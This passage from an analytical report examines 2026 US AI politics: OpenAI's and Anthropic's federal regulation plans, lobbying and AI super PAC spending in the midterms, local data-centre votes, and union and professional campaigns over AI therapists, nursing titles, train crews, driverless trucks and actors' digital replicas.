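OpenAI's plan is stricter in one respect. It would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, to test the most capable models before the public could use them. Anthropic would leave the testing to labs and the evaluators they choose, at least at first, and an evaluator's review could come after a model's release.

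Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI could only recommend changes. The lab would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself. If CAISI missed its deadline, even because it had too few staff, the lab could release the model without penalty. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary that shares the plan's title, points out that the requirement would therefore be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead. One advantage of the plan is that no official could hold back a model for political reasons. But if a lab ignored a warning about biological weapons, the government could do little until after the harm was done.

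Anthropic's plan could turn out weaker than it sounds, because it gives legislators several options for how models could be blocked. Under one option, the agency could act only if it showed that the lab had skipped a required step, that the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or that the lab or its evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency's own assessment of the risk would not be enough. Under another option, only a court could impose penalties, perhaps with an exception for emergencies. Labs would then have a reason to look for lenient evaluators. Anthropic acknowledges this danger and suggests that officials could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to labs at random, but this is also optional.

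In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's global affairs chief, Lehane (2026), calls the plan to turn state laws into a federal one "reverse federalism". Khan worries that CAISI could need years to develop reliable tests, and that if Congress preempted state laws before then, California's law would be gone before the federal system worked. OpenAI says the federal framework should come first, so a careful bill could avoid this gap.

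Anthropic sets a stricter condition for preemption and would let states keep all their other AI laws. But the condition compares a federal law with Anthropic's own plan, not with the strongest state law. A federal law could meet that condition and still give labs 15 days to report an incident, five times as long as New York and Illinois allow.

Each plan contains clauses that would help the company that wrote it. OpenAI wants federal agencies to stop using frontier models that haven't had a recognised safety evaluation. Labs that already work with CAISI could meet this condition more easily than foreign developers of open models. Anthropic wants labs to report "distillation attacks", in which somebody trains a competing model on another model's answers. Both proposals have security reasons behind them, but they would also protect the companies' revenue.

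Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI asks Congress to ban open weights or put heavy duties on small labs. Anthropic would lower the computing threshold to a tenth of the one in state law, but its financial thresholds would still exempt small companies that spend little. The law would mainly expand to cover rich labs with few customers. OpenAI gives no figures, so Khan can't tell whether its audits would spare start-ups or act as a "tollbooth" for those that reach the frontier. The plans therefore offer little evidence that the leading labs want safety law to keep out newcomers, though the final thresholds could change that.

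### What the companies spend on lobbying

Anthropic spent $1.97 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1.2 million, both company records, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic's spending had more than doubled in a year and OpenAI's had nearly doubled, which implies that they spent just under $1 million and a little over $600,000 in the same quarter of 2025. Based on Stan's growth rates, they spent about $3.5 million and $2.2 million in the first half of 2026.

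Meta spent $5.99 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, nearly twice as much as the two labs combined, while Oracle spent $2 million and Nvidia $1.25 million. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta spent another $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company.

The labs spend more on federal lobbying relative to their revenue than the older companies do. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at about $30 billion a year and OpenAI's at about $24 billion, while Meta and Nvidia each took in more than $200 billion in their last full financial year. For every $1 million of revenue, Anthropic spent roughly $260 on lobbying and OpenAI $200, compared with about $120 for Meta and $23 for Nvidia. This makes sense if a Washington office costs about the same for a small company as a large one, and if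 rules on frontier AI affect most of what a lab sells but only part of what Meta or Nvidia sells.

None of these figures shows how much a company spent lobbying on safety rules. OpenAI and Anthropic reported lobbying on cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement. Federal reports also leave out state lobbying, which may matter more because only states have passed frontier AI laws.

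### Who paid for the 2026 campaigns

The companies' lobbying budgets look small next to the election money. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million in commitments and wanted light regulation under a single national law. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups involved in AI politics, reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. NOTUS (2026) reported that the group's other early donors included the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity.

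Leading the Future copied Fairshake, which had spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. Fairshake built up a large fund, rewarded friendly candidates in both parties and attacked unfriendly ones. Leading the Future likewise has an arm for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans.

Public First began a few months later as a counterweight. Its arms are Jobs and Democracy, for Democrats, and Defending Our Values, for Republicans. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, half of it in July 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. This condition may matter less than it appears to, since a group that gets money for policy work can shift other donations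 to campaigns.

Many voters could not have known that AI money was behind an advertisement. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that committees linked to AI spent more than $2.8 million supporting at least seven candidates for Congress in Texas. The committees had generic names, and their advertisements did not mention AI. Leading the Future also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that these transfers broke disclosure rules.

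Published spending totals differ because they count different things:

- Gage's figure of $72.3 million comes from a tracker run by the news site Transformer. It covers what AI-focused super PACs had reported spending for or against particular candidates by 6 November.
- Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The two trackers probably include different committees.
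- NOTUS' figure of $125 million is what Leading the Future and its affiliates, including nonprofits, raised in the second half of 2025. Much of this never went into reported campaign spending.
- The $250 million in White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, adds crypto super PACs, which spent about $170 million of it.

By Transformer's count, the groups that favour stricter rules or attack the industry spent $44.4 million, compared with $27.9 million for Leading the Future and its allies. The industry-backed side had raised more but held much of it back. Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* puts outside spending on all House and Senate races at $3.69 billion, and even the higher AI total was about 2% of that.

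### The primary fight over Alex Bores

More than a quarter of the AI money went into one race, the June 2026 Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, was a candidate. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million.

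The side backing Bores spent nearly twice as much as the side attacking him, but he came second to Micah Lasher. The attacks may not have caused his loss, since Lasher was the favourite anyway and had other outside support (Fortune, 2026). Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was hardly a defeat for regulation. Much of the two sides' spending may have cancelled out, as in Tullock's contests between evenly matched rivals.

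Leading the Future may have cared more about influencing other politicians than about winning the seat. If sponsoring a safety law brings millions of dollars in attack advertisements, a cautious legislator may choose another subject. But Public First had shown that sponsors could also expect help. Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law 13 days after the primary, so the attacks evidently didn't deter everyone. However, nobody can count the bills that legislators decided not to introduce. Bores thought the spending had mainly drawn attention to AI.

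### What happened in November

The AI networks spent far less on the general election. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished the year's campaigns with more than $20 million unspent. In October, OpenAI's Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

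Backing safe candidates makes a political committee look powerful. White found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Fairshake's spokesman advertised the combined success rate of about 92%. A politician who sees only that figure may fear the committee more than its record in competitive races justifies.

The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Public First had better results overall, but it also backed more Democrats, in a year when they won both houses of Congress. Democrats gained at least seven Senate seats, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026), and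 more than 40 House seats, by Gage's later count.

Gage names 13 general-election candidates whom the two networks backed, not counting Leading the Future's winners in safe seats. The difference between the networks is much less impressive when these 13 are sorted by party.

| Network | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Public First | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |

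Someone who knew only the candidates' parties could have guessed 12 of the 13 results. In Florida's 25th district, Democrat Jared Moskowitz, backed by Leading the Future, beat Republican Scott Singer, backed by Public First. The only Republican winner was Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, whose main opponent was an independent. Crypto super PACs spent almost $13.5 million against the independent.

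Money could still have changed the margins. A Republican who lost by five points might have lost by seven without Leading the Future. Comparing these candidates with similar ones whom no AI committee supported could test this, but a sample of 13 is probably too small for a reliable answer. The results do show that a few million dollars from an AI committee cannot reliably save a candidate in a bad year.

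### Committees that attacked the industry's candidates

Two other committees, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, tried to make AI money a political liability. Guardrails Alliance drew support from AI-industry employees, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. Rob Flaherty, who had worked on Kamala Harris' 2024 presidential campaign, led Tomorrow Together with Karthik Ganapathy. Both committees cared more about who controls AI than about the technical risks that concern Public First.

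All six candidates that Tomorrow Together attacked in the general election lost, as did all five that Guardrails Alliance attacked. Both committees attacked Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the total is ten candidates. Nine of the ten were Republicans, and Gage warns that their defeats are hard to separate from the Democratic wave. Husted lost to Sherrod Brown even though the crypto industry had spent $64 million to keep Brown out of the Senate.

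The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles. His defeat is better evidence that the attacks worked, because a Democratic wave can't explain it. But this is one race, and a challenger, local issues or other spending could also have decided it.

AI may have mattered to voters even if AI committees didn't. In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters can give that answer about several issues, and the figure doesn't show how AI changed their choice. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises the view of the technology journalist Casey Newton, who listed anger at the government's support for AI companies alongside high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption. If that anger helped cause the wave, the industry's unpopularity hurt the candidates it funded.

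### Local votes on data centres

Voters had a more direct say about the data centres that run AI models, and backed bans, moratoriums or other limits in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. These results don't depend on how voters felt about a candidate, though Democrats' high turnout may have affected some of them. The places that voted were also not typical, because residents usually put such a measure on the ballot only where opposition is already strong.

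Olson's theory helps explain why people organised against data centres before they organised against dangerous models. A data centre's noise and demand for land, water and electricity fall heavily on one community, whose members know each other and what they stand to lose. The risk of an AI catastrophe is spread over everyone. So the votes don't show that people in Ohio, where almost half of the measures were, want yearly audits of frontier labs.

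Politicians have nevertheless connected the two subjects. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after calling for an immediate moratorium on new data centres. *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026) collects victory speeches on the same theme, including Brown's line "I do not work for data centers." Labs that expected to bargain with Congress over audits now also have to deal with legislators who won votes by opposing the industry in general.

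### Does Anthropic want strict rules out of conviction or for profit?

Anthropic's support for strict rules has two possible explanations. Its leaders may believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, or they may expect regulation to hurt competitors more than it hurts them. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the company's June plan would revive the accusation that it wanted to lock in its dominance. Both motives could be present, but they would lead to different behaviour. A company acting from conviction should accept rules that cost it money and give it no advantage. One acting for profit should favour duties it already meets, resist expensive ones and try to extend the rules to its smaller or open competitors.

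Some of the record fits the commercial explanation. Anthropic already publishes a safety framework, reports on its models and risk reports, so a law requiring these would cost it less than it would cost a lab starting from nothing. In 2024 Anthropic asked California legislators to amend SB 1047 so that the state could not enforce it before harm had occurred, and then gave the amended bill only cautious support. A reputation for safety may also attract staff and business customers. Anthropic's $40 million in gifts came to little more than 0.1% of a year's revenue at the spring 2026 rate, which would be affordable as advertising.

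Other parts of the record are harder to explain by profit alone. A government that can block dangerous models is most likely to use this power against the labs with the most capable ones, including Anthropic. The company also wants states to keep their laws until Congress passes a strong one, while a lab that mainly wanted lower costs would probably accept a weaker national law sooner. Anthropic's thresholds would exempt most small competitors, and the company has not asked Congress to ban open models.

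Each of these points has a possible commercial explanation too. Anthropic may expect to pass safety tests more easily than its competitors, and state laws may not bother it because they require roughly what it already does. Its change of position since 2024 could reflect either concern about safety or commercial interest. Its models became much more dangerous in those two years, which would give a company worried about safety reason to want stronger rules. But it also grew from a challenger into one of the largest labs, which would make barriers to competition more valuable to it.

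OpenAI's record is just as mixed. It has supported a government test that cannot block a release, followed by preemption of state laws, which is roughly what a profit-seeking lab would propose. Its support for mandatory audits is harder to explain by profit, unless OpenAI expected Congress or the states to impose something worse for it. OpenAI may also sincerely think that officials should not decide which models the public can use.

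Leading the Future's donors argue that regulation protects established companies and helps China. They spent $8.1 million opposing a sponsor of the RAISE Act, which is odd if they mainly want to protect start-ups, because the act exempts small labs. Their campaign makes more sense as opposition to state regulation in general, or as a defence of the large labs in which some of them own shares. They could also sincerely fear that fifty different state laws would slow American AI development.

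Positions that go against a firm's commercial interests would be better evidence of its convictions than its published plans. If a regulator delayed one of Anthropic's most profitable models while a competitor's stayed on sale, and Anthropic still supported the regulator's powers, that would be strong evidence of conviction. OpenAI could show that it cares about more than preemption by supporting strong federal duties in a bill that left state laws in place. Andreessen Horowitz could show conviction by accepting a strict rule that exempted start-ups but covered the largest labs, including those it partly owns. Private letters to legislators would also be useful evidence, since a company that asks for strict rules in public may ask for exceptions in private.

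## Professions and labour unions

At least seven US states have laws restricting AI therapists, while only three have enacted a frontier AI law. Therapists, nurses, actors and truck drivers have little to do with how labs train their models. But AI could take over part of their work, and they already had organisations that knew how to get a bill passed.

### How these groups pay for politics

Olson's theory predicts that most members of a large profession will leave lobbying to others, and most do. The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers says it represents more than 20,000 licensed social workers, of whom just over 5,000 are active members. Their dues are enough to fund a director of legislative affairs. In return, members get services such as guidance on new laws, and the chapter used its announcement of the state's AI therapy law to recruit more members. A state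 licence also makes a profession easier to organise, because it defines who belongs and gives every licence holder something to lose.

In 24 states, a union and a private employer can agree that everyone covered by their contract must contribute to the cost of bargaining. The other 26 states forbid this, though the ban doesn't apply to railway and airline unions. Public employees have not had to pay anything since a 2018 Supreme Court ruling, and private-sector workers who object can refuse to fund a union's political spending. Compulsory fees therefore pay for offices, staff and contact with members more than for lobbying, but unions can use all three when an AI bill comes up.

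Only about a tenth of American employees belong to a union. Most programmers and call-centre workers, whose jobs may be among the first to go, are not members, so union demands reflect the worries of drivers, nurses and performers more than those of office workers.

| Demand | What members gain | What the public may gain |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved tasks: only licensed people may do certain work | Less competition | Fewer incompetent providers |
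| Protected titles: no AI "nurse" or "doctor" | A clearer distinction from cheaper substitutes | Knowing whether a human is giving the advice |
| A required human operator | Jobs | Someone to step in when the machine fails |
| Consent and pay for digital copies | Income and control | Fewer fakes |
| Notice and bargaining before automation | Time, severance pay, a say in how it happens | A chance to catch faults early |

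### What a licence is worth

*Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market* (Kleiner and Krueger, 2013) found that about 29% of American employees needed a government licence for their job. Licensed workers earned about 18% more than similar workers without a licence, though the licence may not have caused the whole difference. *The Prevalence and Effects of Occupational Licensing* (2008), by the same economists, put the gain at about 15%, roughly what a worker gains from a union.

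Certification, which protects a title but lets anyone do the work, was associated with a much smaller gain than licensing. A law that reserves therapy for licensed people should therefore be worth more to therapists than one that only stops chatbots from calling themselves therapists.

Licensed workers earn more than unlicensed ones, but this doesn't prove that licences create rents, meaning pay above the competitive level. A research brief from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, leaves open whether licensed workers earn more because they have restricted the supply of workers or because customers value their reputations. Kleiner (2017) is more sceptical, finding in *The influence of occupational licensing and regulation* that the gains go mainly to people who are already well paid, without clear benefits to consumers.

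A dispute over teeth whitening shows what can happen when a profession polices who may do its work. By 2003, spas and salons in North Carolina were offering the service for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the state's dental board, on which practising dentists had to hold six of the eight seats, according to a massage therapists' association's summary of the case (ABMP, *NC Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC*). Most of the complaints were about the low prices, and few mentioned harm to customers. The board sent the whiteners 47 cease-and-desist letters.

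In February 2015 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that North Carolina's dental board was not exempt from antitrust law, because no state official had actively supervised its campaign against teeth whitening by non-dentists (Mintz, 2015). The decision did not itself strike down the state's restrictions on whitening (Doyle, 2015). A state can still reserve the work for dentists, but it can't let them enforce that restriction against their competitors without supervision.

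### Truckers' wages and train crews

Federal rules limited competition in trucking until 1980, and drivers in the Teamsters union shared in the profits. Rose (1987), in *Labor Rent Sharing and Regulation*, estimated that union drivers earned 50% more than non-union drivers under regulation and less than 30% more after it. Together, union drivers lost between $950 million and $1.6 billion a year. Pay for truck drivers outside the regulated industry didn't change significantly, as one would expect if the extra pay had come from the regulations.

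A later study of company accounts, *Compensation, unionization, and deregulation in the motor carrier industry*, found that average pay barely changed at the unionised firms that survived. But many unionised firms did not survive, so some drivers may have lost well-paid jobs rather than taken a pay cut. Either way, drivers had good reason to defend rules that made freight more expensive for everyone else.

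The railway unions' demand was about safety as well as jobs. Technology had let American railroads cut crews from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, and some began to run trains with one. In July 2013 an oil train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and the fires killed 47 people. Canadian investigators could not establish that a second person would have prevented the disaster.

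The Federal Railroad Administration proposed a two-person minimum for train crews in 2016 and dropped it in 2019, saying its accident data did not show that one-person crews were less safe. It also tried to override state laws on crew size without setting a federal minimum, much as the failed moratorium on state AI laws would have done. A court threw out that decision in 2021, and the agency adopted a two-person rule in 2024.

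The evidence had not improved much. In *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024), the Federal Railroad Administration admitted that it had too little data to put a dollar value on the rule's benefits. It noted that accidents caused by human error had risen from 0.95 to 1.34 per million train miles between 2013 and 2022. But most trains had two-person crews throughout that period, so the increase is weak evidence of what a second person prevents. The agency also described a hypothetical accident in which a lone engineer collapses on a train that lacks an automatic stopping device. Installing the device would prevent such an accident for less money than hiring a conductor.

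The railroads' figures were no better. According to Trains' *FRA issues rule requiring two-person train crews*, their trade association cited a 63% drop in employee casualties since 2000, but most of that drop also came while trains had two-person crews.

About 13,500 people and organisations commented on the rule, and more than 98.5% of them supported it. That figure mainly measures how well the unions had organised, but some comments contained evidence. A former engineer described sounding the horn and bell at a small child on the track. The child stayed there until the conductor ran out onto the front of the engine and waved the child away.

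A federal appeals court upheld the rule by two votes to one on 11 August 2026, in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration*. The court held that an agency may act on research, testimony and informed prediction without waiting for accidents to occur, and quoted an earlier opinion that an agency "need not suffer the flood before building the levee". The ruling settled that the rule was legal, which requires less evidence than showing that it saves lives. The National Taxpayers Union, a group that campaigns against regulation and taxes, still says that no substantial data support the rule.

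The rule requiring two-person train crews lets a large railroad run a train with one person if it can show that this is at least as safe as using two. The railroad must then report its safety record every year. This exception protects the public from paying forever for a job that isn't needed. The locomotive engineers' union, BLET, wants a permanent requirement for a certified engineer and a certified conductor.

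### AI therapists, doctors and nurses

Illinois's law on AI therapy, which Governor Pritzker signed on 1 August 2025, has no such exception. The social workers' association campaigned for the bill, and Representative Bob Morgan and Senator Ram Villivalam sponsored it. Both chambers passed it unanimously. The association also thanked the state's licensing department for advising on the law (IDFPR, 2025).

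The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy. They may use AI to schedule appointments, send bills and prepare notes, but may not let it talk with clients therapeutically, detect their emotions or make treatment decisions on its own. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials are exempt.

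The law also keeps out human competitors. The social workers' chapter, NASW-IL (2025), explains to its members that people without a licence can no longer offer such services by calling themselves coaches. The limits on how a "licensed professional" may use AI do not cover physicians, whose state medical society supported the bill. These clauses fit the theory that professions protect their market, though there are also ordinary reasons to restrict unqualified coaches.

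As evidence of danger, the association cited one chatbot that had told a journalist it was fine to take methamphetamine before driving a cab and another that had told a user to commit suicide. In *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), the licensing department said the law would protect providers' jobs as well as patients.

Better evidence exists on both sides. In 2025, researchers presented chatbots with simulated mental-health problems and found that many general-purpose models responded badly. In the same year, Michael Heinz and colleagues published a trial of Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, with 210 adults. After four weeks, depression symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among its users with depression, much more than in the group waiting for access. Staff monitored the conversations and could step in, so the trial doesn't show that an unsupervised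 chatbot is safe. But Illinois would not let a therapist offer Therabot to clients even with monitoring, and developers cannot get an exemption by producing a better chatbot and stronger trial evidence.

Someone who can't find a therapist may get no help if chatbots are banned. *AI Use in Mental Health*, a review of state bills by the law firm Manatt, mentions both the shortage of providers and studies in which chatbots improved symptoms. A fair test would compare a chatbot with the care, often none, that its users would otherwise receive.

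Other states followed Illinois anyway. The Becker's Behavioral Health article *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Most of these laws reserve therapy for humans, and Vermont's law gives this as its purpose. Tennessee's law forbids only AI systems that claim to be qualified mental health professionals. Utah lets chatbots provide mental health support if they make the required disclosures, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*.

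Laws on professional titles are narrower and easier to justify. California's AB 489, which became law in October 2025, forbids AI systems to imply that they hold a health-care licence. The California Medical Association and the service employees' union SEIU sponsored it, and the Assembly passed it 79 to 0 (California Legislature's *Health care professions*, 2025). Assemblymember Mia Bonta, who introduced the bill, cited chatbots posing as licensed practitioners and companies selling "AI nurses" for hire (Office of Assemblymember Mia Bonta, 2025). Her office also pointed to research in which children overestimated how trustworthy AI systems are. This evidence doesn't show how many patients have been harmed, but companies lose little worth protecting when the law stops them from falsely claiming a licence.

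The weak point is enforcement. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) explains that each profession's licensing board can seek court orders against violators. Physicians hold eight of the 15 seats on the Medical Board of California. If a board treated useful medical software as falsely posing as a licensed professional, California would have the same problem North Carolina had with its dentists.

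An Oregon law that took effect in January 2026 bans AI systems from using nursing titles. Nieubuurt's *HB 2748 Staff Measure Summary* (2025), the legislature's summary of the bill, records a discussion of the risk that patients would be confused. The Oregon Nurses Association has opposed marketing AI tools as replacements for nurses (Chief Healthcare Executive, *Ensuring that AI tools aren’t called ‘nurse’*). In Washington State, supporters testifying for a similar bill listed worker protections alongside patient safety and transparency (Washington State Legislature, *House Bill Report*).

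### Legal advice from chatbots

Lawyers had less need for new laws than therapists did, because every state already restricts the practice of law to people with a licence. In January 2023 the start-up DoNotPay dropped a plan to have AI tell a defendant what to say in traffic court through an earpiece. Its founder said state bar officials had threatened him with jail.

A 2025 New York bill, S7263, sponsored by Senator Kristen Gonzalez, would make a chatbot's owner liable for advice that would be illegal for an unlicensed person to give. It covers law and more than a dozen other licensed fields, and a disclaimer would not be a defence. The bill would benefit lawyers, but that alone doesn't show that they asked for it.

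Chatbots have invented court cases, and people who rely on these cases can lose their home or their claim. But the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, estimated in 2022 that poor Americans got no help or too little with 92% of their serious civil legal problems. Regulators can use consumer law to punish the seller of a bad product without reserving all legal work for lawyers. The Federal Trade Commission made DoNotPay pay $193,000 for advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one.

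### Actors and writers

Hollywood's unions won their first AI rules by striking. Writers struck for 148 days in 2023, and the studios agreed that AI could not count as a writer and that they would not force writers to use it. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck for 118 days and won a requirement that studios get actors' consent for digital replicas and pay them. If a studio uses an actor's replica in place of days the actor would have worked, it must pay for those days.

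SAG-AFTRA then turned to legislators, since a contract binds only the companies that sign it. It sponsored California's AB 2602, which became law in 2024. Under that law, a contract clause that lets a company replace a performer's work with a replica is void if the clause doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably clearly and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union. A companion law, AB 1836, protects performers after their death. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which the music industry strongly supported, extended similar protection to voices.

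These laws needed little safety evidence, because they deal with who owns a face or a voice. They protect actors less if studios can create a performer who resembles nobody in particular. New York took a step toward addressing this in December 2025, when it required advertisers to disclose synthetic performers. Disclosure may embarrass advertisers, but it doesn't restore the work actors lose to synthetic performers.

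### Drivers and the safety record of driverless cars

In 2023, the Teamsters sponsored California's AB 316, a bill to require a trained human safety operator in autonomous vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds. The state would have had to study the vehicles' effects on safety and jobs for at least five years before dropping the requirement. The Senate passed the bill 36 to 2, but Governor Newsom vetoed it, saying that the motor vehicle department already had enough authority. He vetoed a successor, AB 2286, in 2024.

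Supporters of the bills argued that a loaded truck can weigh 80,000 pounds and that few driverless trucks had a safety record. They also stressed the loss of jobs. Pay and benefits make up about 40% of the cost of running an American truck, so requiring a human operator would remove much of the reason to automate it. The Teamsters' strict rule would have slowed an unproven industry, but it would also have taken away most of the profit the industry could earn by proving itself.

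Driverless cars show how researchers could test the safety claim. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, compared its cars' crash rates over 56.7 million miles without a human driver with those of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. There were 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, but that figure is based on only a few crashes. A later Waymo update, covering 127 million miles to September 2025, put that reduction at about 90%.

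Luigi Di Lillo and colleagues, from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, examined insurance claims from 25.3 million driverless miles in 2024. They found two injury claims, where human drivers would have caused about 26.

This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the streets where they operate. It leaves several things out:

- **Deaths.** American drivers kill roughly one person per 100 million miles. If the death rate is R per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is about e^(−Rn). This falls to 5% when n is 3/R. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock used this reasoning to show that a fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers.
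- **Other vehicles and companies.** City taxis say little about trucks at motorway speed. Nor does Waymo's record vouch for its competitors. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, a rival company, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco, and California suspended its permits, partly because it had withheld information about the crash.
- **Dangerous driving that injures nobody.** Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses. No child had been hurt, so crash figures would have missed it.
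- **The effect of an operator.** The studies compare driverless cars with human drivers, not with driverless cars that have someone ready to take over. An attentive operator might prevent some of the remaining crashes. But attention fades when a machine does nearly all the work. In 2018 a test car from Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its operator was looking at a phone.
- **Jobs.** No injury rate shows what happens to taxi drivers.

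The figures make it hard to justify requiring a human operator in every Waymo car on safety grounds. For trucks, a rule like the one for train crews would make more sense than permanently banning driverless trucks or allowing them immediately. The state could require an operator by default and drop the requirement for each company that proved its trucks were at least as safe without one. More than 5,000 people a year die in American crashes that involve large trucks, so unnecessary delay could also lead to deaths.

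### Notice before automation

The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, launched a Workers First Initiative on AI in October 2025 to pursue state laws and union contracts together. The federation wants stronger bargaining rights, limits on surveillance and automated management, protection for creative work, and a role for workers in how companies develop and introduce AI.

Its California affiliate had already sponsored Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act. The bill would have required employers to tell workers in writing before using software to make important decisions about them, and to have a human review decisions to discipline or fire them. Supporters relied more on cases of opaque or mistaken decisions than on injury statistics. Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, objecting that it would cover even harmless tools.

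Requiring employers to give notice before they automate burdens the public less than reserving a task for human workers, because employers can still automate once the notice period ends. A notice requirement may therefore be easier to defend than a rule requiring a human operator, but it also protects workers less. A right to bargain helps workers more when they have a union that can strike, as the actors showed.

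### Should safety laws protect jobs?

Workers often see failures before managers and regulators do. A nurse notices that software has missed a dying patient, and a conductor knows which safety system keeps crashing. Managers may prefer not to hear about these failures, and a worker without job protection takes a risk by complaining. The rail rule drew on first-hand accounts that no accident database contained.

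The workers who lose their jobs also suffer. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found in 1993 that experienced workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs were still earning about 25% less years later. Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter estimated in 2009 that death rates among experienced male workers rose by 50% to 100% in the year after such a layoff. Customers who get cheaper freight or therapy will not compensate these workers unless a law requires it.

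Critics reply that a safety rule is an expensive way to help these workers. It raises prices for everyone, including patients and passengers who are poorer than the workers it protects, and it can keep a safer product off the market. Severance pay, retraining or wage insurance would help displaced workers without requiring anyone to pretend that their jobs were needed for safety. This is a good argument against permanent protection, but it is less convincing where legislators do not intend to fund the alternatives.

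A rule requiring a human operator is easier to judge when its safety purpose is separated from its economic one. If the operator prevents accidents, there should eventually be evidence of it, and the requirement should end where there isn't. If the purpose is to share the gains from automation, legislators can decide openly how much to pay and for how long.

### Influence on rules about catastrophic risk

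Professions and unions have shaped laws on the use of AI at work far more than laws on frontier models. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that 29 states had enacted 109 AI laws that year by 1 July. Both Republican and Democratic states were regulating professional licensing and AI in mental health, while the few laws on frontier models were all in Democratic states. A ban on AI therapists is easy for legislators to support because an organised profession backs it, voters understand it, and it doesn't require anyone to evaluate a frontier model.

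The main duties in the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws do not resemble anything on the unions' list. Whistleblower protection comes closest, and Connecticut enacted it for employees of frontier labs without the other duties. SAG-AFTRA supported SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed it. The clearest union demand in a federal frontier bill is the Obernolte–Trahan draft's requirement for 60 days' notice of AI-related layoffs, which is unrelated to catastrophes.

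Unions probably matter more as a source of votes and resistance. Their opposition to federal preemption helps protect state frontier AI laws as well as the state laws that unions sought themselves, and teachers' unions helped fund one of the political committees that campaigned against candidates the industry backed in 2026. But unions also cooperate with the labs. In 2025 the American Federation of Teachers accepted $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic for an academy that trains teachers to use AI.

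Requiring human operators could reduce catastrophic risk in some places. If power stations and hospitals keep human operators, those operators can take over when an AI system fails or someone attacks it. But unions win such rules one occupation at a time, where they have members. OpenAI and Anthropic both list AI that automates AI research among the most serious dangers, and few AI researchers belong to a union.

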